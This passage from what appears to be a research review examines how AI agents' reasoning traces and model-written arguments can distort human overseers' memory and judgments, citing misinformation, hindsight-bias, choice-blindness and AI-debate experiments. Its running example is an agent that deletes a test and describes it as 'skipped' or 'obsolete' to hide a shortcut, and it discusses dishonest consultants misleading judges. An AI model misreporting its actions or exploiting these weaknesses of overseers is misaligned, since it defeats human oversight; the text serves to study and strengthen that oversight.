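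They suggest that people judge a detail by how easily it comes to mind, without considering who said it. If so, a single model that restates a claim could affect an overseer's memory as much as several witnesses who agree, even though the restatements add no evidence. The overseer's confidence would be a poor guide to whether the memory was accurate. In the first experiment, students' accuracy on misled details stayed near chance almost regardless of how sure they were. In the second, only the most confident answers were clearly more accurate.

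It is unclear how far this extends to a long trace. Few experiments have gone beyond three repetitions, and O'Donnell and colleagues point out that the effect could level off or even reverse with more. A reader who meets the same claim ten times on one page may skip it or begin to wonder why the agent keeps insisting on it. Repetition across documents and days may be more worrying because people generally learn better from spaced repetition. In their history of the misinformation effect, Loftus and colleagues describe an experiment in which people accepted repeated misinformation more often when it came through different media. A claim would be repeated in this way if it moved from the trace to the summary, then to a dashboard and a meeting.

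### From witnesses to overseers

The case for worrying about overseers' memory depends on four premises:

1. The overseer saw the evidence before reading the reasoning.
2. The reasoning misstates the evidence.
3. The overseer doesn't notice, or notices and gives way.
4. A later verdict relies on memory.

In a laboratory, the experimenter makes sure that the first two conditions hold and that the test depends on memory. In real oversight, any of the four conditions can fail, so the effect on verdicts should usually be smaller than in the laboratory.

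Many overseers don't read the evidence first. A reviewer might start with the agent's report, read the reasoning and the log side by side, or never open the log. Someone who reads only the reasoning can form false beliefs about the log, but they have no memory of it to distort. If a reviewer reads the reasoning before the log, the third experiment by Wiechert and colleagues gives some reason to hope that they will remember what the log says. But that order would also make them more likely to anchor on the agent's answer.

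Among the misstatements, "skipped" contradicts the log, like the wrong traffic sign, while "obsolete" adds to it, more like the broken glass. Most of what an agent writes about its own log may well be accurate, and accurate restatements help people remember. In the rough figures from 1978, a true statement added about 7 points and a false one took away about 20, so reading an account would improve memory overall unless more than about a quarter of its statements were false. That is reassuring about a typical detail in the log, but less so about the details that matter most, since an agent that has taken a shortcut is probably most likely to misdescribe the step where it did so.

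Reviewers are more likely to notice a misstatement when they remember the log clearly. *Does blatantly contradictory information reduce the misinformation effect?* (O'Donnell and Chan, 2025) describes a 1979 experiment by Loftus in which people who were given blatantly contradictory information were not misled by it. A reviewer who was startled by the deletion will probably object to "skipped", but one who scrolled past it among hundreds of routine commands probably won't. Nothing in the log contradicts "obsolete", so remembering the log well doesn't help a reviewer catch it.

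Delay makes a false detail harder to notice. In the 648-student experiment, students given a misleading question were right 46% of the time if it came straight after the slides and 31.5% if it came just before the test. Loftus and colleagues suggested that a weaker memory is easier to alter, but their experiment can't confirm this, because the later question was also fresher in students' minds at the test. In either case, a reviewer who reads the log on Monday and the agent's explanation on Friday, just before writing a report, is in a similar position to the students who did worse.

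Unlike most witnesses, overseers have the advantage of knowing who is talking. In a 1980 experiment by Dodd and Bradshaw, people rejected false details about a car accident when they learned that the account came from the driver's lawyer. An agent explaining its own conduct has a similar interest in the outcome. But knowing the source protects overseers only if they see the agent as an interested party, and a trace can look more like a neutral record than a defense. Noticing a problem is also not always enough, since the participant who doubted the tattoo was told that the records differed and still ended up reporting it.

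The last premise fails most obviously when the log stays open on the screen. A reviewer who doubts whether the agent skipped or deleted the test can scroll up and look, but one who has accepted "skipped" has no reason to check. In some experiments, participants could replay the original film during the test, even from the moment that refuted the false detail, and some still gave the false answer. Memory can't explain those answers, so these participants either didn't look carefully or trusted the account over what they saw. Reviewers of long logs also rely partly on memory even when the log is open, because they have to connect a line on the screen with one they read half an hour earlier.

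The argument is therefore strongest when nobody goes back to the log, such as when one reviewer reads it and then briefs everyone else from memory.

### The missing experiment

No experiment appears to have had people examine evidence, read a genuine reasoning trace about it, and then take a test of their memory of the evidence. The chatbot experiments come closest, but they used scripted falsehoods. The studies of displayed reasoning tested people's verdicts rather than their memory.

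Such an experiment could use logs from real coding agents and participants who can read them. Researchers would first compare each trace with its log and mark which details the trace reports correctly, misstates or leaves out. Participants would all study the same logs and then split into five groups.

| After studying the log, the group reads | What the group is for |
|---|---|
| An unrelated text of the same length | Measures ordinary forgetting |
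| The genuine trace | Measures the overall effect of reading it |
| The same trace with its misstatements corrected | Isolates the effect of the misstatements |
| A summary of the genuine trace | Tests what most overseers see |
| The genuine trace, with the log open during the test | Tests whether access to the evidence protects people |

The comparison between the genuine and the corrected trace matters most because both cover exactly the same details. An agent's natural mistakes probably cluster in the confusing parts of a log, which people would remember badly anyway. If we compared misstated details with correctly reported ones, we couldn't tell whether the agent's misstatements or the confusing log had caused the memory errors.

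Half of the memory questions should offer the false detail as an option (did the agent delete the test or skip it?) and half should leave it out (did the agent delete the test or rename it?). If readers of the genuine trace do worse only on the first kind, they are filling gaps or deferring to the agent. If they do worse on both, the trace has damaged their memory of the log or blocked access to it. Paying people for correct answers about the log would reduce deference, and response times could reveal interference that doesn't show up in accuracy. Participants should also rate their confidence and judge whether the agent's report was honest, since distorted memory matters to oversight mainly if it changes a verdict.

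The test would need to run on the same day and again after a week. Each test should ask about different details, because the first could cause the errors that the second is meant to measure. Participants should not take a memory test before reading the trace, since recalling an event can make people more open to misinformation about it. The researchers would need about 115 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the average in the misinformation literature.

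The hardest part would be finding enough genuine misstatements without planting any. Researchers might have to check hundreds of traces against their logs, line by line. This checking would be valuable even before the study began, because it would show how often agents misdescribe what they did and whether they do so more often when they have something to hide.

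## Confusing sources and misremembering one's own verdict

Reading a model's reasoning may also cause source confusion, where a reviewer misremembers where a detail came from. The reviewer in the coding case may remember "obsolete" as part of the log when it came from the model's reasoning. Unlike the misinformation effect, source confusion can leave the remembered detail intact. The reviewer may also forget that they first suspected a cover-up. Most of the research on these two mistakes studied people who wrote with a chatbot, predicted political events or read persuasive articles, so it applies to overseers only by analogy.

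### How people infer where a memory came from

*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) set out the framework that much later work relies on. In this framework, people infer where a memory came from, because the memory has no label that names its source. They rely on qualities such as how much they can picture, when and where it seems to have happened, and how much thinking went with it. *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring* explains that memories of one's own thoughts usually have less perceptual detail and more traces of mental effort than memories of outside events.

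People also use plausibility to judge where a statement came from. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of someone who decides they must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics. Such guesses are often right, but they fail when a source does something unusual. In the coding case, plausibility would help the reviewer work out that "obsolete" came from the agent, because logs rarely contain opinions. It would mislead them about "skipped", which test software often prints.

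Similar sources are easier to confuse. According to *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information*, sources can be similar in appearance or meaning, and poor attention harms memory for the source more than memory for the content. *Children's ability to edit their memories when learning about the environment* lists long delays as another cause of confusion. An agent's log and its reasoning are similar because both are text and mention the same files and commands, and a reviewer may read them in the same window within minutes. A witness who watches a film and then reads about it has more cues for telling the two apart.

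Fluency could also lead a reader to later mistake a model's point for their own. Fluent text can feel like something the reader thought of, just as it can seem truer.

### Forgetting which ideas came from an AI

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested whether people who write with a chatbot remember what came from it. For each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, 184 people in the United Kingdom and the United States suggested five ideas of a few keywords each, then wrote a sentence about each idea. A chatbot helped with half of the ideas and half of the sentences. When it helped with ideas, participants had to paste its text instead of typing their own.

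About six days later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the second session would involve memory. The table shows regression estimates of how often they were right about the source.

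| Idea | Sentence | Right about the idea's source | Right about the sentence's source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With AI | Own | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Own | With AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

People did worst when they had written their own sentence about an idea from the chatbot. They claimed the idea as their own about 62% of the time, an error rate worse than chance. Their confidence in these answers averaged 80 out of 100 and was barely higher when they were right.

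### Separating memory from guessing

As in the eyewitness tests, people who have forgotten can still guess right, so Zindulka and colleagues used a statistical model to separate remembering from guessing. Let s be the probability that someone who recognises an item truly remembers its source, and let g be the probability that they guess "AI" if they don't. Then

AI items correctly called AI = s + (1 − s)g

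own items correctly called own = s + (1 − s)(1 − g)

Remembering raises both shares, whereas a habit of guessing "AI" raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount. The two shares therefore add up to 1 + s, whatever g is. Someone who called everything AI would be right about all of the AI items and none of their own, so the shares would add up to 1 and s would be 0.

The model estimated that people truly remembered the source of 39% of the ideas and 62% of the sentences they recognised. When they had forgotten, they guessed "AI" for 43% of ideas and 60% of sentences, so they tended to credit themselves with the ideas and the AI with the sentences. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that an idea feels like one's own thought, while a polished sentence sounds like a chatbot.

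The bias for sentences is less certain, because the model's estimate of guessing is partly based on unfamiliar sentences that people wrongly recognised. Eight of the 20 unfamiliar sentences contained a proper name, such as an invented product, and a few participants took brand names as a sign of AI. Those eight sentences may have pushed the estimate towards "AI".

The estimates for ideas are also averages over quite different situations. Applying the two equations to the table gives rough guessing rates for each. When people had forgotten where an idea came from, they guessed "AI" about 11% of the time if they had written the sentence themselves, and about 64% of the time if the chatbot had helped with it. They seem to have inferred where the idea came from based on where the wording came from.

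An overseer who takes notes could easily mistake an agent's claim for their own finding. Suppose they read in the agent's reasoning that a test was "skipped as obsolete" and write in their own words that the test covered a feature nobody uses any more. A week later the note reads like their own finding, and they might count the agent's claim twice.

Writing with an AI differs from judging one in other ways. Participants had to separate their own work from the chatbot's, and could sometimes remember the effort of thinking something up. A reviewer deciding whether a statement came from the log or the trace has no such memory, since they wrote neither. But reviewers have good reason to notice where a statement came from, which participants lacked. A terse log and a conversational trace may also differ in style, which 58% of participants mentioned as a clue. The 39% and 62% figures therefore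 can't serve as estimates for overseers. No group in the experiment only read the AI's text, which is what overseers mostly do.

### Believing one had thought so all along

People's memories of their own opinions are also partly inference. In hindsight bias, an event seems more predictable after people learn that it happened than it did before. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, divide the bias into memory distortion, beliefs about how likely the event was, and beliefs about one's own ability to predict it. Memory distortion matters most for an overseer's first verdict, and it can occur without the other two. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people remembered their expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, even though they rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than before.

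The best-known demonstration is Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). Students read a 150-word description of an event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Some groups also read a final sentence saying which outcome had happened, and for three out of four of these groups the sentence was false. Students who read no outcome gave the British a 33.8% chance of winning, while those who read that the British had won gave them 57.2%. Across all the events, reporting an outcome raised students' estimates of its likelihood by an average of 10.8 percentage points. It also changed which facts they considered important. Students who read of a British victory gave more weight to the fact that British officers had learned caution after sharp reverses.

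Some of that increase may be reasonable learning, but learning can't so easily explain the result of Fischhoff's second experiment. Another 80 students read the outcomes but had to answer as they would have without knowing them. Their estimates for the reported outcomes were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who hadn't known. The students who had read the outcomes either didn't notice the effect on their answers or couldn't undo it.

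These students only had to imagine not knowing the outcome. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, tested memory directly. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students in Israel estimated the chances of 15 possible events on each trip, such as a meeting with Mao. Afterwards they tried to recall their estimates. After a gap of two weeks, 67% of students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. After three to six months, 84% did, though the difference between the two delays could just about be chance. For events they believed had not happened, the bias was weak, with 57% of students mostly remembering lower probabilities than they had given.

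Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and one of the failures was a preregistered study from 2025. Still, researchers have found hindsight bias in many other settings, including medical diagnosis, jury decisions and elections, according to *Can knowledge of election results change recall of our predictions?*.

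The same paper describes two ways in which an outcome could distort the memory of a judgment. It may damage the old memory or make it harder to retrieve, or people may anchor on what they now know when they try to reconstruct their earlier view. Suppose the reviewer gave the agent's report a 30% chance of being honest after reading only the log, then 80% after reading the reasoning. If they can't recall the first figure, they might start from 80%, adjust down a little for their earlier doubt, and settle on 65%. They would then believe they had leaned towards accepting the report from the start.

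### From outcomes to arguments

A model's reasoning gives the reviewer an argument, though, rather than an outcome. In *Hindsight bias in the absence of outcome knowledge*, Kreis, Pachur and Groß (2021) found that people can show hindsight bias without learning the right answer. Their 292 participants estimated the populations of countries. Relevant feedback caused hindsight bias even when it was indirect, but the correct numbers didn't cause it in participants who thought the numbers were film budgets. Information apparently has to seem relevant to the question to cause the bias, and a model's reasoning nearly always seems relevant.

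The closest match to reading a model's argument is *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018). In a screening session, students reported whether they believed spanking is an effective way to discipline children. In a later session, they read a one-sided text that either supported or opposed their belief, then reported their current belief and tried to recall their original one. The first of the two experiments had 128 participants, according to The Journalist's Resource. Students who read a text opposing their belief changed their minds more, and their recollections tended to shift towards their new belief. The amount of belief change explained the link between the kind of text students read and how accurately they remembered their original belief.

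If overseers resemble the people studied for their beliefs about spanking, the distortion will mostly affect those whose minds the reasoning changed. Their accounts of the review also matter most, since an investigator may want to know what persuaded them. They could honestly but wrongly answer that the reasoning made no difference. But a reviewer's suspicion is only minutes old, while a belief about spanking may rest on years of experience. That could make the suspicion easier to forget, or it could be easier to remember because it is recent and specific.

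A reviewer who read the reasoning before forming any view has no first verdict to misremember, but can still misjudge what they would have concluded alone. A CIA (1999) chapter on intelligence analysis describes experiments in which about 320 people answered factual questions from almanacs. People who later saw the correct answers tended to remember having known more than they did. The bias was stronger when people saw new questions with the answers marked and had to respond as if they hadn't seen the answers. Similarly, a reviewer may sincerely believe that they would have accepted the report without reading the reasoning.

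### Defending a choice one did not make

People may even accept a false account of what they thought. In a later study of beliefs about gun control, Wolfe and Williams (2020) showed some participants the opposite of the belief they had reported earlier and asked them to verify it. In the results so far, 80% of these participants confirmed it as their own. This resembles choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that their choice has been replaced. In the original experiments, researchers secretly swapped photographs of faces after people picked the more attractive one. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

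Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this on the kind of judgment that developers use to train language models. Fifty online workers each read 20 pairs of AI responses and chose the better response in each pair. For ten of the pairs, a new page then showed one response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. In four of those ten, the response shown was the one the worker had rejected. The page didn't show the other response or whether the worker had picked A or B.

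Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants didn't object to any. Wu sorted the justifications by which response they seemed to describe.

| Justification | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that the response was not the one chosen | 18 | 9.0% |
| Described the response they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the substitute | 42 | 21.0% |
| Too vague to tell | 71 | 35.5% |

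One participant had picked a response that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed a response that called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised this as "specific and accurate information".

The table makes the headline figure of 91% less striking. Only 21% of the justifications clearly defended the substitute. More than a third matched the original choice, so those participants may have written from memory without reading the page closely, or noticed the swap and kept quiet. Nine people who had not objected described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Language models did most of the sorting. They counted a complaint about the quality of the displayed response as a failure to notice unless the participant also said it was the wrong response.

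Many of the participants' preferences were probably weak. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs, while random choices would match about half. Some of the paired responses may have been very similar, since Wu excluded only pairs whose text differed by about a tenth or less. A reviewer who has just decided that an agent lied about deleting a test would probably notice if the screen showed that they had judged it honest.

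The 91% figure also doesn't measure how often training labels are wrong, because participants had already recorded their real choices and an ordinary rating system does not swap them afterwards. Wu's experiment shows that some people will defend a choice they did not make when a page presents it as theirs. It did not use a model's reasoning to change anyone's choice or test whether people who accepted the substitute would choose it if asked again. Wu cites earlier studies in which swapped choices did change people's later preferences for faces and their voting intentions.

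### Model judges and corrupted labels

Wu then asked whether models would make more reliable judges. Each of 15 models compared 200 pairs of responses and explained its choices, after which the experimenter congratulated it on choosing the other response. Nine models accepted this false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. When the models first gave only their choice, without an explanation, four of the 15 accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, while six models still rejected nearly every false statement. The models' earlier answers remained in the conversation, so the experiment tested whether they checked those answers and provides little evidence about human memory.

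In another condition, the experimenter correctly described the model's choice but said the other response was much better and the model should reconsider. Among the 13 models with usable data, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. The models included GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and current ones may switch less often.

The last experiment tested reward models, which learn to predict people's preferences and whose scores developers use to train other models. Wu trained two small ones, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on Anthropic's preference data after reversing between 0% and 50% of the labels at random. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the smaller model's average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses. Halving the larger model's gap took 32.6%. Accuracy, the usual quality check, measures how often a reward model ranks a pair correctly, and it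 fell only slightly. The smaller model's accuracy dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed and by 4.5 with 30%.

Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the clearest difference in score left the signal largely intact, but reversing them on the 30% with the smallest difference nearly destroyed it. Wu argues that choice blindness is also most likely in these close calls, but the evidence comes from the model judges, not the human raters.

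Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each prompt. With half the labels reversed, the chosen responses were no better than random ones, although the reward model's scores kept rising as the number of responses grew. A label that is wrong half the time carries no information, so the lack of improvement is expected. The rising scores are a more useful warning, because a developer who watched only those would think selection was working. But Wu set the error rates in all these tests, so they show how bad labels would affect a reward model, not how many bad labels human raters produce.

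### Which of these mistakes a record would catch

In the coding case, source confusion, hindsight bias and choice blindness would each leave the reviewer with a different false belief, and a written record would need different information to expose each one.

| What the reviewer wrongly believes | What would expose the mistake |
|---|---|
| The log said that the test was obsolete | The saved log |
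| They thought the report was honest before reading the reasoning | A dated verdict from before they read it |
| They filed a verdict of "honest", when they had filed "dishonest" | A separate copy of the verdict they filed |

Searching the saved log would show where "obsolete" came from, but not what the reviewer first thought. A record of only the final verdict could make the reviewer more likely to misremember that first judgment, because a file showing that they accepted the report seems to confirm their belief that they had always found it honest.

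A replaced verdict is the hardest of these mistakes to catch with a record, because the record itself is wrong. Wu's participants had a written statement of their choice in front of them, and in 42 cases they defended the choice written there. Something similar could happen if a model wrote up the review and misreported the reviewer's verdict. To catch the error, the reviewer would need a reason to check and an independent copy of the verdict.

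## Opposing arguments: does debate protect the judge?

If one argument pulls a judge towards its conclusion, an opposing argument might pull the judge back. This is part of the appeal of debate over consultancy, in which the judge hears only one side. Several experiments with human judges have compared debate and consultancy. Most used model-written arguments, so they are direct evidence of how such arguments affect verdicts. However, the judges read arguments addressed to them rather than reasoning traces.

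### How one argument could cancel another

Suppose that an argument for the right answer moves a judge's log odds towards that answer by a, and an argument for the wrong answer moves them away from it by b. If the judge simply adds the two effects, then after a debate

log odds of the right answer = log odds before reading + a − b

After a consultancy, only one of the two effects applies. Suppose a judge starts at 50% confidence in the right answer, with a = 1.5 and b = 1. A consultant who argues for the right answer moves the judge to 82%, and one who argues for the wrong answer moves them to 27%, which is 73% confidence in the wrong answer. A debate moves them to 62%, so they favor the right answer, but with less confidence than they would have had in either consultant's answer.

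The judge moves in the right direction only if a is larger than b, so debate depends on errors being easier to expose than to hide. In the invented coding case, an opponent could easily expose "skipped" by pointing to the deletion in the log, but would find "obsolete" harder to attack.

If both arguments are equally persuasive, they cancel and the judge returns to their initial view. That would protect the judge's independent judgment from distortion, but the judge would have learned nothing. Even if the argument for the right answer is more persuasive (a > b), a judge who starts with the wrong belief may keep it. In the example, a judge who initially gave the right answer a 30% chance would raise that to only 41%.

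The judge also has to weigh both sides evenly. Confirmation bias or a tendency to be swayed by the last speaker would favour one side. People do seem to take some account of both sides, since in the exam experiment they were less lenient after two-sided explanations than after one-sided ones.

### Debates between people

Early support for debate came from experiments in which people played the part of the models. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, argue and judge questions about science-fiction stories. Only the debaters had read the story, but they could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine.

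Judges were right after 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04). Dishonest consultants deceived them 40% of the time. When judges got a consultancy wrong, it was most often because they couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opponent can supply that evidence, but in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to make good use of the story. In a quarter of all the debates they got wrong, judges had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

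Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were right 78% of the time after its debates and 80% after its consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges as a consultant, since they were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). GPT-4 is a 2023 model, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

The experiment also can't show whether debate protects a judgment someone has already formed. The judges saw only the evidence the debaters chose to show them, and in 91% of debates they started out between 45% and 55% confident in each answer. Michael and colleagues list strong prior views and confirmation bias among the things they did not test.

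### Verdicts before and after a debate

Two later experiments recorded judges' verdicts before they read any arguments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. They gave a verdict and a confidence rating, spent three rounds questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o consultant, and then gave both again. The models had scientific sources to cite, and the consultant argued for the right answer about half the time.

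Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Mainstream and sceptical judges both gained about 7 percentage points from debate. Rahman and colleagues report that debate helped mainstream judges most, by 15.2 points compared with 4.7 for sceptical ones, but these figures are the differences between final accuracy after debate and after consultancy. The difference was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy by more than 7 points.

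Most of this damage came from consultants talking judges out of correct verdicts. Mainstream judges switched from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancies, compared with 8.6% of debates. Sceptical judges' pattern of changes did not differ significantly between the two. Mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after also became more confident, by 20.0 points after consultancy and 9.9 after debate.

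Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used less familiar subjects, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules, and a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or abandoned research into them. The five human experiments had 507 participants. Of these, 92 judged one debate each and 80 judged one consultancy each.

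Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate (p = 0.028). After consultancy, accuracy did not really change (51.3% to 48.8%), yet judges' average confidence rose from 57% to 73%. In the debate group, average confidence rose from 58% to 68%.

The final figures make the gain from debate less impressive. Accuracy after debate was 57.6%, which with 92 judges is not reliably better than a coin toss, and the gap of about 9 points between this and final accuracy after consultancy could be chance. Judges who started with a false belief about the general topic went from 20% to 44% accuracy, so most of them were still wrong. However, 19 judges changed from wrong to right and only 4 from right to wrong, a more lopsided pattern than random changes of mind would have produced. Random changes would also have raised accuracy a little, because the group as a whole began below 50%.

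The published percentages from both experiments make it possible to work out what happened to right and wrong first verdicts separately.

| | Right first verdicts that judges gave up | Wrong first verdicts that judges corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 43 of 283 (15%) | 74 of 165 (45%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 85 of 275 (31%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
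| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

Debate corrected wrong verdicts no more often than consultancy did. But judges who were right at the start usually stayed right under debate, and did so more often than under consultancy. This is the best evidence that an opposing argument can protect an independent judgment, and the pattern appears with two sets of questions and two generations of models. In both experiments, though, judges based their first verdict on what they already believed. An overseer who has studied a log has better grounds for a first verdict and might hold it more firmly against a lone consultant.

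Carro and colleagues also tested whether debate's benefit carries over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one on the same general topic. Accuracy was 50.6% on the question before the debate and 58.4% on the one after it. Carro and colleagues write that the benefit transfers, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests), and the confidence interval for the 58.4% figure runs from 49% to 67%.

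### What the opponent adds

A debate differs from a consultancy in two ways. The judge sees a case for the other answer, and someone attacks the first case. Signal detection theory gives a rough way to separate these. In a consultancy the judge accepts or rejects one argument, so their sensitivity, d′, can be calculated from how often they side with honest and dishonest consultants. Now give the same judge an argument for each answer and let them pick whichever makes the better impression. Their expected accuracy is

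Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ converts a position on the standard normal curve back into a proportion. The formula assumes that the judge's impressions of the two arguments vary independently and that neither debater's rebuttals have any effect.

In the experiment with human debaters, judges sided with dishonest consultants 40% of the time. Overall accuracy was 74%, so if half the consultants were honest, as planned, judges sided with honest ones about 88% of the time. Those rates correspond to a d′ of 1.43, which predicts 84% accuracy in debate, the same figure Michael and colleagues found. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges ended up agreeing with 84% of consultants who were right and 63% of those who were wrong. Those rates predict 68% accuracy in debate, and the observed accuracy was 70%.

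So in both cases, seeing an argument for each answer would explain almost all of debate's advantage, even if the debaters had ignored each other. Rebuttal could have mattered more in Carro and colleagues' experiment. Their consultancy judges could not tell right answers from wrong ones at all, which predicts about 50% accuracy in debate. The observed accuracy was 57.6%, but chance could explain the difference.

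This doesn't show that rebuttal is useless. A debater who expects an opponent may avoid claims that are easy to refute, so debaters' arguments may be more honest than a consultant's. The calculation also ignores what judges already knew. But these experiments don't show that errors are easier to expose than to hide. Researchers could test that directly by comparing ordinary debates with pairs of arguments whose writers never saw each other's text.

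### Voting, discussion and model judges

Carro and colleagues got their best human results by combining verdicts. They put people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and weighted each person's vote by their stated confidence. The groups were right 45.8% of the time before reading the debate and 65.3% after. With a simple majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%.

The groups existed only in the analysis, and their members never met. Voting also makes the effect of debate look larger than it is for individuals, because a majority vote exaggerates whichever way people lean. Most people were wrong before the debate, so majorities were wrong even more often, and the reverse held afterwards. Across the experiments from which Carro and colleagues drew the groups, about 59% of individuals were right after the debate. If three voters had that accuracy and their errors were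 unrelated, their majority would be right about 63% of the time, which is roughly how well the groups did. This slightly eases the worry that reading the same text leads everyone to make the same mistakes.

Weighting votes by confidence gave only a small extra benefit, two groups out of 72, but highly confident judges were right more often. Among judges who had read a debate, either alone or before a discussion with other people, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 75.0% of those with a confidence of at least 85. An overseer who relied only on these most confident judges would still be wrong a quarter of the time and would have to discard nearly three quarters of the verdicts.

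Discussing a debate after reading it did not help. Accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% in groups of two to four people who talked for up to ten minutes. Among people who discussed the debate with two models, one assigned to each side, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase could be due to chance.

Results for model judges were mixed. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was not quite statistically significant, and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models could already answer many of the questions correctly, so debate had fewer errors to correct and more chances to introduce new ones. In another test, Carro and colleagues told each of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either the true or the false general belief, then made them agree on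 a verdict. Forcing agreement lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. The losses came from panels in which most copies held the true belief, where accuracy fell from 93% before the discussion to 82% after it.

### When the model is usually right

A consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time is a deliberately harsh comparison. Most models that people oversee are right more often, which makes deferring to them work better. If GPT-4o had argued for the right answer in three quarters of the COVID-19 consultancies, and judges had reacted to right and wrong consultants as they actually did, their accuracy would have been about 72%, slightly higher than after debate.

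Recchia and colleagues studied this more realistic situation in two experiments. In both, participants knew that the model was usually but not always right, and its answers were right three times out of four. The questions came from contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, so most participants knew little about them. The models are now old. In the first experiment, people chatted with a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote the opposing arguments. The same version of GPT-4 wrote the answers for the second experiment.

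In the first experiment, 192 participants gave a probability for each of four questions, chatted with the model, and then gave a new probability. Half of them also read an argument for each of the two possible answers before the chat. Reading the arguments weakened the influence of the model's own answer. On average, log odds moved towards the model's answer by 1.07 among people who had read both arguments and by 1.60 among the rest. With these average shifts, someone who started at 50% would end at 74% after reading the arguments and at 83% without them.

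People who read both arguments were also more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that analysis. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, at 73% with the arguments and 69% without. Both groups were less accurate than the model, which would have scored 75% alone.

Calibration, the match between people's stated probabilities and how often they were right, was worse with the arguments. The average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.376 with them and 0.329 without. Recchia and colleagues explain that people who had not read the arguments deferred to the model with more confidence, and the model was usually right. With a less accurate model, that confidence would have hurt their scores. Opposing arguments may therefore make overseers do somewhat worse on ordinary cases but better when the model fails. Whether that tradeoff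 is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong and how much harm its mistakes do.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from people resisting the model. Recchia and colleagues read 72 conversations in which people got the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model had switched to supporting the right answer. In 40, people had noticed the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Looking for contradictions would work less well on a model that is consistently wrong or good at deception.

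The design drew on an older technique called considering the opposite. Recchia and colleagues cite 1984 work by the psychologist Charles Lord and his colleagues, which showed that confirmation bias can shrink when people explicitly consider other possibilities. But reading someone else's case for the other answer differs slightly from making one. Before accepting the agent's report, a reviewer in the coding case could write down what the log would look like if the agent had been hiding a bug. This takes more effort than reading an opponent's argument, but it makes the reviewer go back to the log, and no second model can mislead them. None of the debate experiments tested this version.

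### Research that strengthened wrong beliefs

Overseers with time and a search engine might find the opposing arguments themselves. In the second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, gave a new probability, researched online for about 20 minutes, and gave a final probability. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up.

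People were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before it, including when the answer was wrong. This happened even in a later group who earned an extra $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias. People may have raised their confidence whenever they found support for any of the model's claims, although a wrong answer can rest mostly on true claims. In the coding case, a reviewer can confirm that the agent ran the tests and that they passed, but neither fact shows that the bug is gone.

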